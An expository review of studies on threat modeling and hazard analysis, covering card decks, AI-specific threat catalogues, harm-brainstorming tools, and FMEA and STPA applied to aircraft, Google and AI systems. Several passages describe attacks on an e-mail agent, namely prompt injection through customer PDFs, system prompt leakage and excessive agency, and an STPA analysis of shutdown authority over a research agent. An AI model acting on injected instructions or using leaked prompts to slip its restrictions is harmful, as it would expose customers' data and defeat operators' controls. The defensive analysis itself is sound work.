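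People can apparently get some use out of a method without mastering it. After a month, 21 participants said they had implemented at least one of their measures, and 20 said they used ideas from the method in their daily work. But in a short quiz, only 17 could identify something the key asset needed, and only 13 could identify something the asset did.

Within 120 days, Cyber Command had introduced eight kinds of new protection based on the plans, and the researchers could check the records for three of them. A second login step for 80 accounts stopped attackers from taking over five privileged ones. New sensors on 1,331 previously unmonitored computers detected 541 attempted intrusions, of which 194 were rated high or critical. In a 24-hour trial, outside researchers invited by Cyber Command found three previously unknown flaws in a public web server.

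### What a study without a comparison group can establish

The New York records are good evidence that the new protections helped. The five accounts had no second login step before the study, and the attackers got as far as that step. Staff could not monitor the 1,331 computers until they installed the sensors.

It is much less certain that the threat modeling method was responsible. Security professionals already knew about two-step logins in 2017, so an hour with an attentive researcher who asked "What worries you about your systems?" might have produced many of the same proposals. The participants were volunteers, and their leaders were following the results. The city also moved the whole unit into a new organization halfway through the study, which might have brought changes anyway. To test this, a comparison group could have had the same hour of conversation without the method, or received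 the training a few months later.

The study also doesn't show how many threats the staff missed, because it had no reference list of threats to compare against. The figure of 541 depends mostly on how many attacks there were and how many computers lacked sensors. The three flaws in the web server are even weaker evidence about what the staff could find, since outsiders discovered them and the staff contributed only the idea of inviting those outsiders.

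The subtitle of the follow-up article by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, *Applied Digital Threat Modeling: It Works* (2019), is fair if it means that city staff produced useful plans after two hours of training and that the city acted on them. Stevens and colleagues also rightly point out that many of the proposals were ordinary. The city had been following official security standards but still lacked these basic protections until its staff asked what could go wrong. For an organization in that position, dealing with familiar threats may matter more than finding obscure ones.

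### Who is in the room

In New York, people's answers depended heavily on their jobs. Of the 18 technicians, 16 chose a technical tool, such as a firewall or a server, as the asset everything depended on. Four of the six people the researchers counted as support staff chose something like funding, policies or relationships with other agencies. Four participants realized that their work relied on personal relationships that a change of staff could break, and one proposed a written agreement with the police on sharing information about threats. Technicians alone would probably have missed this risk.

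Many threat-modeling sessions involve a narrow range of people. In the Dutch organizations, the usual participants were the developers, the product owner, an architect and a facilitator from the security team. Testers, operations staff and managers seldom came. Two practitioners said that people who respond to security incidents would be particularly useful because they know which weaknesses attackers exploit, but they rarely had time. Thompson and colleagues tried to recruit clinicians for the medical device study and learned that manufacturers rarely involve them in development, let alone in threat modeling.

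The warfarin workshops largely overlooked handovers between organizations. This may be partly because neither group included a patient or a family doctor, who see those handovers from the other side. But the process map was so narrow that even if a patient had raised the problem, the facilitator might have ruled it out of scope.

The right mix of professions isn't enough either. The two antibiotic teams had almost the same mix but produced very different lists. Some of the difference between teams must come from individual experience or chance, and adding a second team may help more than adding one person to the first. Participants also have to be able to contribute. Dutch practitioners said that participants lost interest when one or two people dominated a session or when it became too technical, and that managers stayed away because they expected sessions to be technical.

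*Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) describes planned experiments to test whether gender, field of study and nationality affect the threats that computer science students find with STRIDE and the priorities they give them. Tuma and Mbaka expected no strong differences in the threats, but thought that women might rate their own work lower than men would, whatever its actual quality. The main reason to expect a mixed team to do better is that people with different backgrounds may notice different things. The experiments could test this, but because each student would work alone, they could not show whether a mixed team actually does better. That also depends on whether its members speak up and listen to one another.

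### Does a good list replace expertise?

A list can give people knowledge they lack. An office worker who has never heard of prompt injection can read a card about it and realize that customers' PDFs go straight to the agent. But they still have to judge whether the attack would work, and security knowledge helps with that. Labunets and colleagues cite earlier case studies in which 70 to 80 percent of the threats that security novices reported were correct, while security experts made almost no mistakes.

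Finding threats that are not on a list is a harder test of the people using it. One Dutch practitioner noticed that teams tended to keep "regurgitating the exact same thing" they had seen in training examples. Another thought that a team could do the work alone after seeing it done once, except for a "last 5%" that only security specialists notice. Nobody measured that figure, and even if it is right, the missed 5 percent could include the worst threats.

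A study that scores participants against a published list can easily make the list look like a better substitute for expertise than it is. Suppose that the e-mail agent faces 20 threats, 12 of which are on the list. Office staff who work through the list recognize 9 of those 12 but find none of the 8 that are not on it. A security specialist without the list finds 4 of the 12 and 4 of the other 8. Measured against the list, recall is 75 percent for the office staff and 33 percent for the specialist, but measured against all 20 threats, the two are nearly equal, at 45 and 40 percent.

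The air traffic experiment can't settle this, because its ratings did not separate listed threats from unlisted ones. Even the experienced mechanics in the fault-tree study overlooked more than half of what the tree left out, so expertise doesn't guarantee that people will find unlisted problems. Still, the best work in the air traffic experiment came from people who had both security knowledge and a catalogue. When Labunets and colleagues interviewed 20 other practitioners in the same industry, the more senior ones tended to want the catalogue after brainstorming, to check whether they had forgotten anything. Beginners are more likely to open it first because they need it to find threats at all, which makes it hard for them to notice what it leaves out.

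## What do question lists and cards find in AI systems?

What a team finds depends heavily on what the catalogues for AI contain, especially if its members are beginners. Researchers have studied this only on a small scale. In security, they have compared the results of AI-specific methods with a published list of risks and with the work of experts. For harms to people, such as a hiring system that rejects good applicants, they have mostly counted the harms participants wrote down or asked whether those harms seemed plausible. None of these studies checked the problems a team listed against what later went wrong.

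### Three methods, one e-mail system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched the literature for threat-modeling methods for AI systems. They screened 337 papers, kept eight, and chose three methods suited to language models. They applied all three to the company system that resembles the e-mail agent in the first section.

Two of the three methods have no software. The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE threats to data, models, processes and their environment, and ADMIn lists attacks on datasets, models and inputs. The third, ThreatFinderAI, is a software tool that looks up threats for each component in a diagram. The researchers examined four processes that they treated as aided by the language model, and the data flowing in and out of them. They then checked which OWASP Top 10 categories each method had identified. One category, which concerns the databases that some models search for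 relevant text, did not apply to this system.

| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
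| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| **Covered, out of 9** | **3** | **4** | **4** |

*Poisoning* means planting bad data that changes how a model behaves, and *unbounded consumption* means making the model do so much work that the service fails or becomes too expensive. Using all three methods together would still have covered only four categories, because ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI covered the same four and the AI-as-a-Service framework added none.

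The most surprising gap is that the AI-as-a-Service framework missed prompt injection for a system that reads PDFs from strangers. The framework includes *evasion*, in which an attacker changes an input to alter the model's behavior. A more lenient scorer might have counted that as prompt injection, which would have tied the framework with the other two.

The researchers applied the methods themselves, so the scores reflect what the methods contain more than what a team would find with them. A team could overlook threats that a method lists, or think of others on its own. The researchers also did not count false threats, and they covered only one system.

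Seven members of the company's development team read a report of the results and rated the methods. They considered prompt injection, data poisoning and information disclosure the most valuable threats. One member said the team would not have caught leaks through cloud services on its own. Developers can therefore learn something new even from a method with large gaps. The members gave all three methods their lowest ratings for finding threats that involve people.

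### Why the diagrams hid five categories

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues say the categories are missing because they require broader thinking about the system's architecture, its suppliers and the people around it. All three methods start from a diagram of components and data flows, and each of the five categories concerns something such a diagram usually leaves out.

*Supply chain vulnerabilities* come from third-party components, such as a pretrained model or a software library that an attacker has altered. The company in the study buys its language model as a cloud service from Microsoft. A data flow diagram shows where data goes while the system runs, but not who built each component. None of the three methods gave analysts symbols or ready-made threats for third-party components such as libraries.

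*Improper output handling* means that another program uses the model's output without checking it. Suppose a customer's PDF contains code, the agent copies the code into a report, and the dashboard that displays the report runs it. The diagram shows the report as an arrow leaving the agent, but doesn't show whether anything checks the report's contents. ADMIn examined outgoing arrows only for possible leaks of private data.

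*Excessive agency* means the model can do more than its task requires. An arrow from the customer database to the agent shows that the agent reads records, but not whether its account can read one customer's records or everyone's, or whether it can delete them. For the e-mail agent, this access determines how much damage a hidden instruction can do. A team that finds prompt injection but overlooks excessive agency may try to filter the PDFs and leave the agent's access unchanged.

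*System prompt leakage* is the exposure of the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A user who gets the model to reveal them may learn how to get around its restrictions, or find a password carelessly left in them. These instructions usually sit inside a process, and none of the data flows the researchers examined carried them. ThreatFinderAI has a symbol for prompts but still did not raise this category.

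*Misinformation* covers false output that people believe. The diagram shows the same arrow for invented sales figures as for correct ones. The harm comes later, when the customer acts on the invented figures, and the diagram shows the customer only as a box at its edge.

Some of these gaps are easy to reduce. A team could write the supplier's name next to each component and list what each agent's account is allowed to do. To cover misinformation, the team needs to ask questions about people. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest marking where false output could spread, who has to check it, and where people might rely on it too much.

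### Picking threats from a list that contains the answers

ThreatFinderAI did far better when its makers, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, tested it in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024). They used the design of a real platform for collecting clinical data and training models on that data. Four experts (two in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science) studied the design and listed 44 threats, using industry reports and research papers.

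Seven people without cybersecurity knowledge then watched a video tutorial and used the tool on the same design. They drew the system with the tool's symbols, went through the threats it suggested, and added the ones they considered relevant to their threat model. The experts judged that four of the seven had identified all the relevant threats: two data scientists, a software graduate, and a pharmacist who knew little about AI and had trouble identifying the system's components.

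The tool contains 96 threats, including all 44 of the experts' threats. Someone who accepted all 96 would have had perfect recall but, if only the experts' threats count as real, a precision of 44/96, or 46 percent. The paper does not report how many irrelevant threats the participants picked, so it is unclear how selective the successful ones were. Von der Assen and colleagues say that users still have to discard less relevant suggestions.

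The tool supplied the threats, so participants only had to judge them and did not have to think of any themselves. They also could not be marked down for overlooking threats missing from the tool, because the experts had not listed any such threats.

The KU Leuven students missed most of the answers even though they also had a catalogue containing all of them. But they had to describe how each attack would work in their system, while ThreatFinderAI users only had to accept a suggestion. The software also matched its suggestions to the components in the diagram, which may have made the list easier to get through.

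The tool's results in the two studies are therefore compatible. It contained every threat on the experts' list but led to only four of the nine OWASP categories in the e-mail system. Although one study counted threats and the other counted broad categories, a high score on the first kind of test clearly doesn't guarantee a high score on the second.

The choices a team makes before it sees any threats can shorten the list further. In a second case described by von der Assen and colleagues, a legal advice company considered using a language model to draft objection letters. The company chose confidentiality as its main goal and treated the accuracy of the letters as less critical because an adviser would check each one. The tool then displayed four of the ten assets it had found in the diagram and suggested six threats to the confidentiality of the customer data. After the team filtered out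 threats to model development, the three that remained were all about exposing sensitive data, so the list did not include invented legal arguments. Omitting that threat is reasonable as long as advisers read the letters carefully, but nothing on the shortened list prompts the team to consider what happens if they stop.

### Counting harms

Studies of harms to people seldom have a reference list of harms, so most count what participants write down. In *FARSIGHT*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested a tool for people who build applications by writing instructions for a language model. Farsight reads the instructions and shows news reports about related AI incidents. It also uses a language model to suggest who might use the application, who it might affect and how it might harm them. Users can explore these suggestions in a branching diagram, delete them or add their own. A simpler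 version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the interactive diagram.

The researchers compared Farsight and Farsight Lite with a written guide that combined Microsoft's questions about harm with a published list of 20 types of harm. All 42 participants worked at Google, and 28 of them used the guide for one application and a version of Farsight for another, either a filter for toxic comments or a math tutor. On average, these 28 listed about four more harms with either version than with the guide.

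That count included harms written by the language model if the participant agreed with them and would report them to colleagues. With the guide, participants had to write every harm themselves. Some of the four extra harms may therefore reflect wider thinking, and some may only reflect that accepting a harm is quicker than writing one, but the count alone can't show how many fall into each group.

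An experiment in *BLIP* (2024) gives a better idea of how much people leave out when they work from memory. Blip is a website of cards on which GPT-3.5 summarizes news articles about the undesirable effects of technology. Nine computer scientists working on social media, voice assistants or virtual reality listed such effects for their own field, first from memory, then by searching the web, and then using Blip.

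| Step | New effects listed | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 6.11 | 7.5 |
| Web search | 3.88 | 8.2 |
| Blip | 7.00 | 10.5 |

*Averages per person.*

Participants could spend 15 minutes on each step, but all of them moved on early because they had run out of ideas. Working from memory, these specialists named only 36 percent of the effects they eventually listed for their own field. A team that has run out of ideas may therefore still be missing most of the effects it could list.

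The experiment is weaker evidence that Blip is better than a web search, because everyone used the web search first. Participants had already listed the most obvious effects before they used Blip, which put Blip at a disadvantage. But they had also spent 15 minutes thinking about the subject, which may have helped. As with Farsight, participants could take ideas directly from the tool.

Blip also broadened the range of subjects people considered. A researcher who studied mental health on social media kept looking for health effects during the web search, and turned to privacy, the economy and free speech only after seeing the cards. In the design experiments described earlier, an example narrowed what people produced. Blip may have had the opposite effect because it shows many examples from different areas of life.

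Finding problems with a whole field is easier than finding them with one product. In a second study, six doctoral students used Blip to look for effects relevant to their own projects. They bookmarked an average of 7.67 articles in about 13 minutes, but only three agreed that the tool had given them new perspectives on their project.

### How the wording of a cue changes the answers

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) collected harms on a much larger scale in *AHA!*. Their system makes a grid with the people affected by an AI system in the rows and kinds of error in the columns. Each cell becomes a short unfinished story. For example, a reader might imagine being a job applicant whom a hiring system has wrongly judged unqualified, and complete the sentence "you may be harmed because". Ninety-eight crowd workers and the language model GPT-3 completed these stories for five uses of AI, including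 hiring, loans and disease diagnosis.

They produced 4,113 answers, and the researchers judged 93 percent of them meaningful, which meant that the answer made sense, described a harm and was relevant to the situation. Nobody checked whether the harms were likely, so this figure is not comparable to the precision figures for security threats.

The crowd and GPT-3 together covered more types of harm than either did alone. In hiring, for instance, they covered 13.6 types per affected group, compared with 11.1 for the crowd and 10.9 for GPT-3. But a combined list can never cover fewer types than either of its parts, and this one also had more answers. A fairer test would have compared it with an equally long list from one source. There is better evidence that the crowd and GPT-3 tended to list different harms. The crowd wrote more about legal trouble, damaged reputations and demeaning portrayals,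 while GPT-3 wrote more about poor service and lost opportunities.

The experiment also shows that cues in a story can strongly steer the answers. When a story mentioned financial strain, more of the answers in the hiring and loan scenarios concerned lost money or opportunities. In three of the five scenarios, the kinds of answers also differed clearly depending on whether the system had wrongly flagged something or failed to flag it. In the content moderation scenario, for example, failing to flag toxic posts led to more answers about demeaning portrayals. The published analysis combines human and GPT-3 answers, so it doesn't show how much the cues steered people.

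Describing an error as repeated instead of one-time made no clear difference. The researchers suspect the wording was too subtle, since one pair of stories differed mainly in saying "posts" instead of "a post". A facilitator who wants a team to think about a failure that builds up over months should probably describe those months explicitly.

Nine professionals who work on or study responsible AI reviewed the results and found harms they believed they would not have thought of. Some wanted to see the list at the start, and others only as a check on their own ideas. The reviewers also pointed out that the tool replaces the work of thinking up harms with the work of reviewing them. The experiment produced an average of more than 800 answers per scenario, which would take nearly three and a half hours to read at 15 seconds each.

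### What people could do after the tool was gone

Wang and colleagues also ran a test that excluded AI-written harms from the count. Participants first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms of an e-mail summarizer without help. They then spent up to 25 minutes on the filter for toxic comments, using Farsight, Farsight Lite or the written guide, with 14 people in each group. Finally, they had another ten minutes to list the harms of an article summarizer, again without help.

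Participants listed an average of 2.42 more harms on their own after using Farsight than before, 3.00 more after using Farsight Lite, and 0.14 fewer after using the guide. Everyone had the same practice and final task, so neither is likely to explain the difference.

Farsight seems to have taught participants a different way to search for harms. At first, most of them started from what could go wrong with the software, such as a bad summary, but afterwards more of them started from who would use it and for what. Those who had used Farsight also paid more attention to people who would never use the software and to harms that lead to further harms. One participant planned to keep following Farsight's sequence of uses, affected people and harms.

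This is the best evidence in these studies that a tool can improve people's own thinking, but the final task came immediately after the tool, so the effect may not have lasted until the next project. The researchers tested for change within each group but did not report a direct test of the difference between groups. Three people in the guide group listed noticeably fewer harms than before, and the researchers suspect that the guide tired them out. A longer list also isn't always broader, because someone who has learned to list affected groups can count one wrong summary as separate harms to the journalist, the publisher and the reader.

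### Ratings in place of a reference list

Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in likelihood or severity between the harms identified with Farsight and those identified with the guide, which makes the higher count less meaningful. Three raters assessed each of 989 harms without knowing which tool had been used. They came from a group of seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom had co-written the paper.

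The raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by *kappa*, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and the three raters scored the likelihood of this as 1, 4 and 3 on a four-point scale. Ratings this inconsistent could easily hide a real difference, so the result is weak evidence that the harms people listed with Farsight were as serious as those they listed with the guide.

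*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) takes a description of an AI product and recommends past incidents that might be relevant to it. The study had 21 participants, mostly graduate students and researchers who were familiar with AI. Each chose or invented a product, drew a plan for assessing its risks, explored the incidents and could then revise the plan. When participants rated their own plans, they rated the revised ones higher on all 11 qualities, including completeness, rigor and confidence.

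People who have just spent time improving a plan are likely to think it is better. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that, without a comparison group or independent ratings, they can't attribute the improvement to the recommendations alone. Some participants described a specific benefit, including one who had started from a "gut feeling" and could later justify the risk ratings with descriptions of real incidents.

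The study's other main result is a success rate of 86.2 percent for the incidents RiskLens recommends. GPT-4o compared them with incidents selected by a simpler text-similarity program and chose those from RiskLens in 212 of 246 pairs. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train RiskLens, so RiskLens had been trained to recommend incidents that GPT-4o would rate highly. The researchers checked 50 pairs themselves and agreed with GPT-4o in 86 percent of cases, which is some reassurance. But the comparison did not involve the study's participants, and an incident can be relevant to a product without helping anyone find a risk they had overlooked.

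The participants also wanted RiskLens to consider things it had left out: which vulnerable groups a product affects, which country's laws apply and which safeguards are already in place. Tang and colleagues added 13 new features based on their comments. People who had a specific product in mind could therefore find gaps in the tool's categories that a team would miss if it only accepted or rejected suggestions.

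*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) came closer to testing whether structured cues are better than a blank page. In ten workshops, 54 people listed benefits, risks and remedies for a companion chatbot or a system that helps allocate donor kidneys. Some teams used a *futures wheel*, in which they imagined that the product had become common and kept asking what would happen next. Others used an *empathy map*, in which they considered what a particular person affected by the product would see, hear, think and feel. Some of the chatbot teams had only a blank canvas.

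The structured methods did clearly better than the blank canvas, so the researchers left the blank canvas out of the kidney workshops. But half of the ten workshops also had an AI assistant, and each team worked with a different combination of product, method and assistance. Only two teams used a blank canvas. In the earlier hospital studies, teams that used the same method differed widely, so two unusually weak teams could account for much of the result.

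The raters worked in law or AI engineering and used AI at least three times a week, but they were not required to know anything about transplants. They agreed with one another fairly well. They could judge whether a risk sounded plausible, but a transplant doctor might know that the hospital had already dealt with it or that it was worse than it sounded.

### Has anyone tested an AI card deck against real failures?

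No published study appears to have tested PLOT4ai, or a similar deck for AI, against failures that a system later had. The OECD's entry for PLOT4ai has a section for use cases, but nobody has submitted one. The OECD also says it does not vet or endorse the tools in its catalogue. Teams may well be using the deck successfully without publishing their results, but then outsiders cannot judge how well it works.

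The same problem affects other decks. Govers and colleagues mention *Judgment Call*, a game in which players write imaginary user reviews of an AI product, and *Responsible & Inclusive Cards*, which contain questions about affected people and governance. They note that few studies have examined how structured brainstorming could help teams assess the effects of AI.

*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026) describes a set of cards about values and harms for designers. Survey participants watched a short video about the cards and rated how clear, useful and comprehensive the cards were on a seven-point scale. The ratings can help a designer fix a confusing layout, but they are weak evidence that the cards are comprehensive, because people who have only watched a video can't know which harms they would miss when using the cards.

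A proper test would check whether the deck has a card for a given failure and whether a team recognizes that the card applies. For the first part, scorers could compare PLOT4ai's original 86 cards with incidents since 2022. They would need strict rules, because a broad card about bias could match hundreds of incidents without helping a team prevent any of them. Testing recognition would require teams to use the deck on a system's design from before the failure, without knowing what happened.

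A good result on one part of this test would not make up for a poor result on the other. Suppose a list covers four of every nine threats that matter, as ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI did with the OWASP categories, and a team recognizes 36 percent of the threats on it, the average recall in the first KU Leuven study. The team would then find about 16 percent of the threats that matter, plus any it thought of without the list. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different systems and measure different things. Even if the team recognized every threat on the list, the list would lead it to only 44 percent of the threats that matter, and the team would have to think of the rest itself.

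## Do hazard analysis methods from engineering find more in AI systems?

Aircraft and chemical plant engineers have methods in which a team works through the system itself instead of a list of known threats. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) points out that some leading AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards.

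Researchers have tried two engineering methods on AI, FMEA and STPA. FMEA is the step-by-step method that the hospital teams used. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed STPA in the early 2000s for systems that depend on software and people. Analysts using STPA also look for ways the parts could cause harm together, even if each works as designed.

### How STPA works

STPA has four stages. We can illustrate them with the e-mail agent from the first section, assuming that an employee reviews each report before it goes to the customer.

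The analysts begin with *losses*, the outcomes the people involved want to avoid, such as a customer losing money because of false sales figures. They then describe the *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. One hazard is that a report with invented figures is ready to go out. The analysts reverse this hazard to get a rule the system has to enforce, which is that a finished report must not contain invented figures.

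Next, the analysts draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what directs whom, unlike a data flow diagram. The manager tells the employee how thoroughly to check, and the employee approves the agent's drafts or holds them back. Downward arrows represent these *control actions*, and upward arrows represent feedback, such as customer complaints that reach the manager.

In the third stage, the analysts consider four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. For the employee's power to hold back a draft, they might write:

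| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The employee lets a draft with invented figures go out. |
| Provided, but unsafe | The employee holds back an accurate draft, and the customer relies on old figures. |
| Wrong time or order | The employee holds back the draft after the customer has received it. |
| Wrong duration | The employee releases the draft before anyone has corrected it. |

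The analysts wait until the last stage to ask why any of this would happen and whether a safeguard exists. In that stage they look for *loss scenarios*, the possible causes of each unsafe action. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, divide these into four groups: the controller may decide badly, it may get wrong feedback or none, its command may never arrive, or the thing it controls may misbehave anyway.

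In the e-mail agent example, the employee may have stopped looking closely after seeing two hundred good reports. The draft may not show which figures came from a crooked scan. The software may send the report even though the employee clicked "hold", or the agent may "correct" a figure by making up another.

The employee's misplaced trust is the slow failure that all three cues in the first section could miss. An FMEA team could find it too, if it treats the employee's check as a step that can fail. If the team treats the check only as a safeguard, it may give the agent's mistakes a low risk score because it assumes the employee will notice them.

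### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A Google outage in 2021 shows why engineers wanted a method that does not start from broken parts. Falzone and Treynor Sloss, who work at Google, describe a program that cuts a service's quota of computing resources when the service regularly uses less than that quota. For one critical service, the program received a figure that was far too low and calculated a new quota to match. The system delayed the change for several weeks so that someone could object, but it never notified anyone. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage.

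The quota program did what its designers intended. They had worked hard on the rule for adjusting quotas but paid less attention to the usage figures the rule relied on. STPA directs analysts to examine both, because every control action in the diagram needs feedback. An FMEA team could also have found the problem by asking how the usage measurement might fail. But Google's data flow diagrams can have more than 100 elements, and Falzone and Treynor Sloss say it is hard to know where to start.

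They report that Google's STPA analyses have found hundreds of scenarios, and that each analysis takes some weeks of an engineer's time. Mylius cites an earlier Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. According to Google, finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". These results are encouraging, but they come from a company that has adopted the method, and they don't show how many of the scenarios were realistic, how many outages the analysts failed to foresee, or what the same engineers would have found with FMEA.

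### Students compare three methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared the methods directly. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots of a possible collision. The students had two hours of training and two hours of analysis for each method. They wrote safety requirements for the software, meaning rules it must follow to avoid causing harm.

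| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |

*Averages over the three systems.*

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated the first column, which they call recall, by dividing the number of requirements found with each method by the total from all three, so the shares add up to 100 percent. They had no reference list of requirements to compare against. The column therefore shows how much the students wrote with each method, and a mistaken requirement would have raised a method's score as much as a vital one.

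The second column is more informative, since writing many requirements of the same kind doesn't raise it. STPA's lead over FMEA is small there, and part of it may come from the scoring. The researchers took some of their categories from a book by Leveson, which probably favors the kinds of problems STPA looks for.

The *STPA Primer*, an introduction to the method, states that the causes found with STPA are a "superset" of those found with other techniques. The students' results don't support this. On average, those using STPA missed 30 percent of the types of requirement found with the three methods combined. They had only two hours of training, which may have limited their results, but the students had no more training in the other methods.

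With STPA, students wrote about 36 percent more requirements than with FMEA and took 23 percent more time, so the extra time seems reasonable. These figures are all rough because each method's average comes from only three group reports.

### A test against hidden flaws in aircraft

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a test of STPA for the US Federal Aviation Administration. About 20 experts from aviation authorities and NASA learned the method and applied it to aircraft systems that had already passed the standard safety assessment. They then compared their findings with real events that had involved those systems, but that they had not known about during the analysis.

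One of the systems was software that shuts down an engine if it is stuck at high thrust while the pilots are abandoning a takeoff. The shutdown keeps the aircraft from running off the runway, but the same command could be catastrophic in flight. The experts therefore asked what could cause the software to register the aircraft as on the ground and the engine as stuck.

They found several design flaws, which *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) summarizes. In one, if a pilot moves the thrust levers faster than usual under certain conditions, three systems interact in a way that shuts down both engines, even if no part has failed.

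The software had shut down both engines of an aircraft in 2016 and again in 2018, without causing an accident. In the 2018 case, the aircraft was stuck on the runway after landing, and mechanics could not find the problem because no part had failed. According to vanHoudt and Thomas, the flaws behind both events exactly matched those the experts had found.

This is much stronger evidence than a count of requirements, because the flaws were real and a standard assessment had missed them. Still, the comparison favored STPA because the systems had already been through the standard process. It could show what that process had missed, but not what STPA would have missed had it come first. Another careful review with a different method might also have found something. Two matching events don't give a success rate without a count of the events the experts failed to foresee. Thomas, who led the evaluation,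 also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

### FMEA and STPA on an image generator

The evidence on AI is much weaker. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked 30 people who assess the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies what they thought of FMEA and STPA. The interviewees heard a five-minute introduction to each method, with a car tire as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for about ten minutes. They liked the structure of both. Several thought that FMEA covers little about the people around a system, while STPA starts with those people and what they could lose. Nobody carried out an analysis, so the interviews don't show what either method finds.

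The same research group then tried both methods on the development and use of models that turn written descriptions into images (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023, *Beyond the ML Model*). They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who develop or evaluate such models. The lead author then analyzed three stages with each method, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and three co-authors gave feedback.

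| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters in a product | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker using the product | 11 | 9 |
| **Total** | **47** | **47** |

The equal totals don't show that the methods are equally good. The researchers didn't try to make the lists complete, and at some stages examined only a subset of the steps or control actions. The same person also led all the analyses, so ideas from one could easily carry over to another.

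Using FMEA, the researchers considered whether each filter that developers apply to training data might fail completely, catch too little, catch too much or do something unintended. They realized that a filter meant to remove foreign-language text might also remove new English words used by particular social groups. The finished model would then serve artists from those groups badly.

STPA revealed the same problem and others involving the people who build the product. For example, the team responsible for ethical guidelines might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. The product team also received no feedback during the product stage from the filter that checks finished images, so the team might set the model's limits wrongly without noticing.

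The researchers judged the results themselves by comparing them with published research and news reports. Some of the failures were already known, such as filters that let sexual images through. The researchers considered others new, including the one about new English words, because they had not seen anyone discuss them. Novelty doesn't show that a finding is true, and nobody checked whether a real filter removes such words. The researchers say that thorough validation is difficult because the failures have not happened yet. But a developer could test the one about new words in an afternoon by running a few hundred recent slang terms through the filter.

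### STPA for an AI agent

Mylius applied STPA to an imagined AI agent that helps with research inside the company that developed it. The analysis started from a published outline of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Mylius worked out the causes of four unsafe control actions, chosen to show a range of problems.

Some of the causes were technical, such as a programming error in a safety function and the lack of any check that the function had worked. Others were organizational. The security staff might not have the authority to shut the system down if research managers objected, or the company might be too rushed to stop work after an incident. A team that asked only how each piece of software could fail would probably find the programming error but miss the limits on the security staff's authority.

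Mylius concludes that STPA can reveal causes that an unstructured discussion may miss. This is plausible, but nobody held such a discussion for comparison. The safety case outline left out some of these causes, but it was not meant to be complete. Mylius also acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. No independent panel judged the findings, and because the system was hypothetical, no later incident could confirm them.

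### Do AI failures come from interactions?

The main argument for using STPA on AI is that the worst failures arise from interactions between parts that each work as intended, so reviewers who ask about one part at a time will miss them. The aircraft software and the Google outage show that such failures happen and that ordinary reviews overlook them. These failures can arise in many places in an AI product, which usually combines a model with filters, other software and several groups of people.

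The AI studies support this argument only in part. In the image generator study, the additional problems STPA found were mostly between teams, such as late requirements and missing feedback. These problems matter, but they could occur in any software company. FMEA also found failures with social consequences, even though it examines one step at a time.

STPA may also have less of an advantage for a model that writes text. A train-door controller can only open or close the doors, so an analyst can go through almost every way a command could be unsafe. The e-mail agent's command is "send this report", and the report can contain anything. Invented figures, another customer's data and a rude remark all belong in the same row of the table, "provided, but unsafe", and the analyst has to think of each one. For that row, STPA helps little more than asking "What can go wrong?"

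Learned behavior is also difficult to analyze because nobody can read the rule a language model uses to fill gaps in a scan, the way an engineer could read the rule Google's program used to cut quotas. One interviewee in the 2022 study said that a model's functions have no clear boundaries inside it, which makes them hard to list for FMEA. Others also had trouble imagining a control diagram of a model. In practice, the analyst draws the model as a single box and assumes that it might do almost anything.

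Even if the analysts can't explain a bad decision by the model, they can still work out where it would cause harm and what should catch it. They can also use STPA to come up with tests, such as sending the agent fifty crooked scans, but the firm has to run those tests to learn whether the agent invents figures.

### Who draws the diagram?

A control diagram contains only what the people who drew it thought to include, so critics can say that STPA just moves the problem to an earlier stage. This happened in the warfarin workshops, where the map was narrow. The image generator study has a similar gap, which starts in its list of losses.

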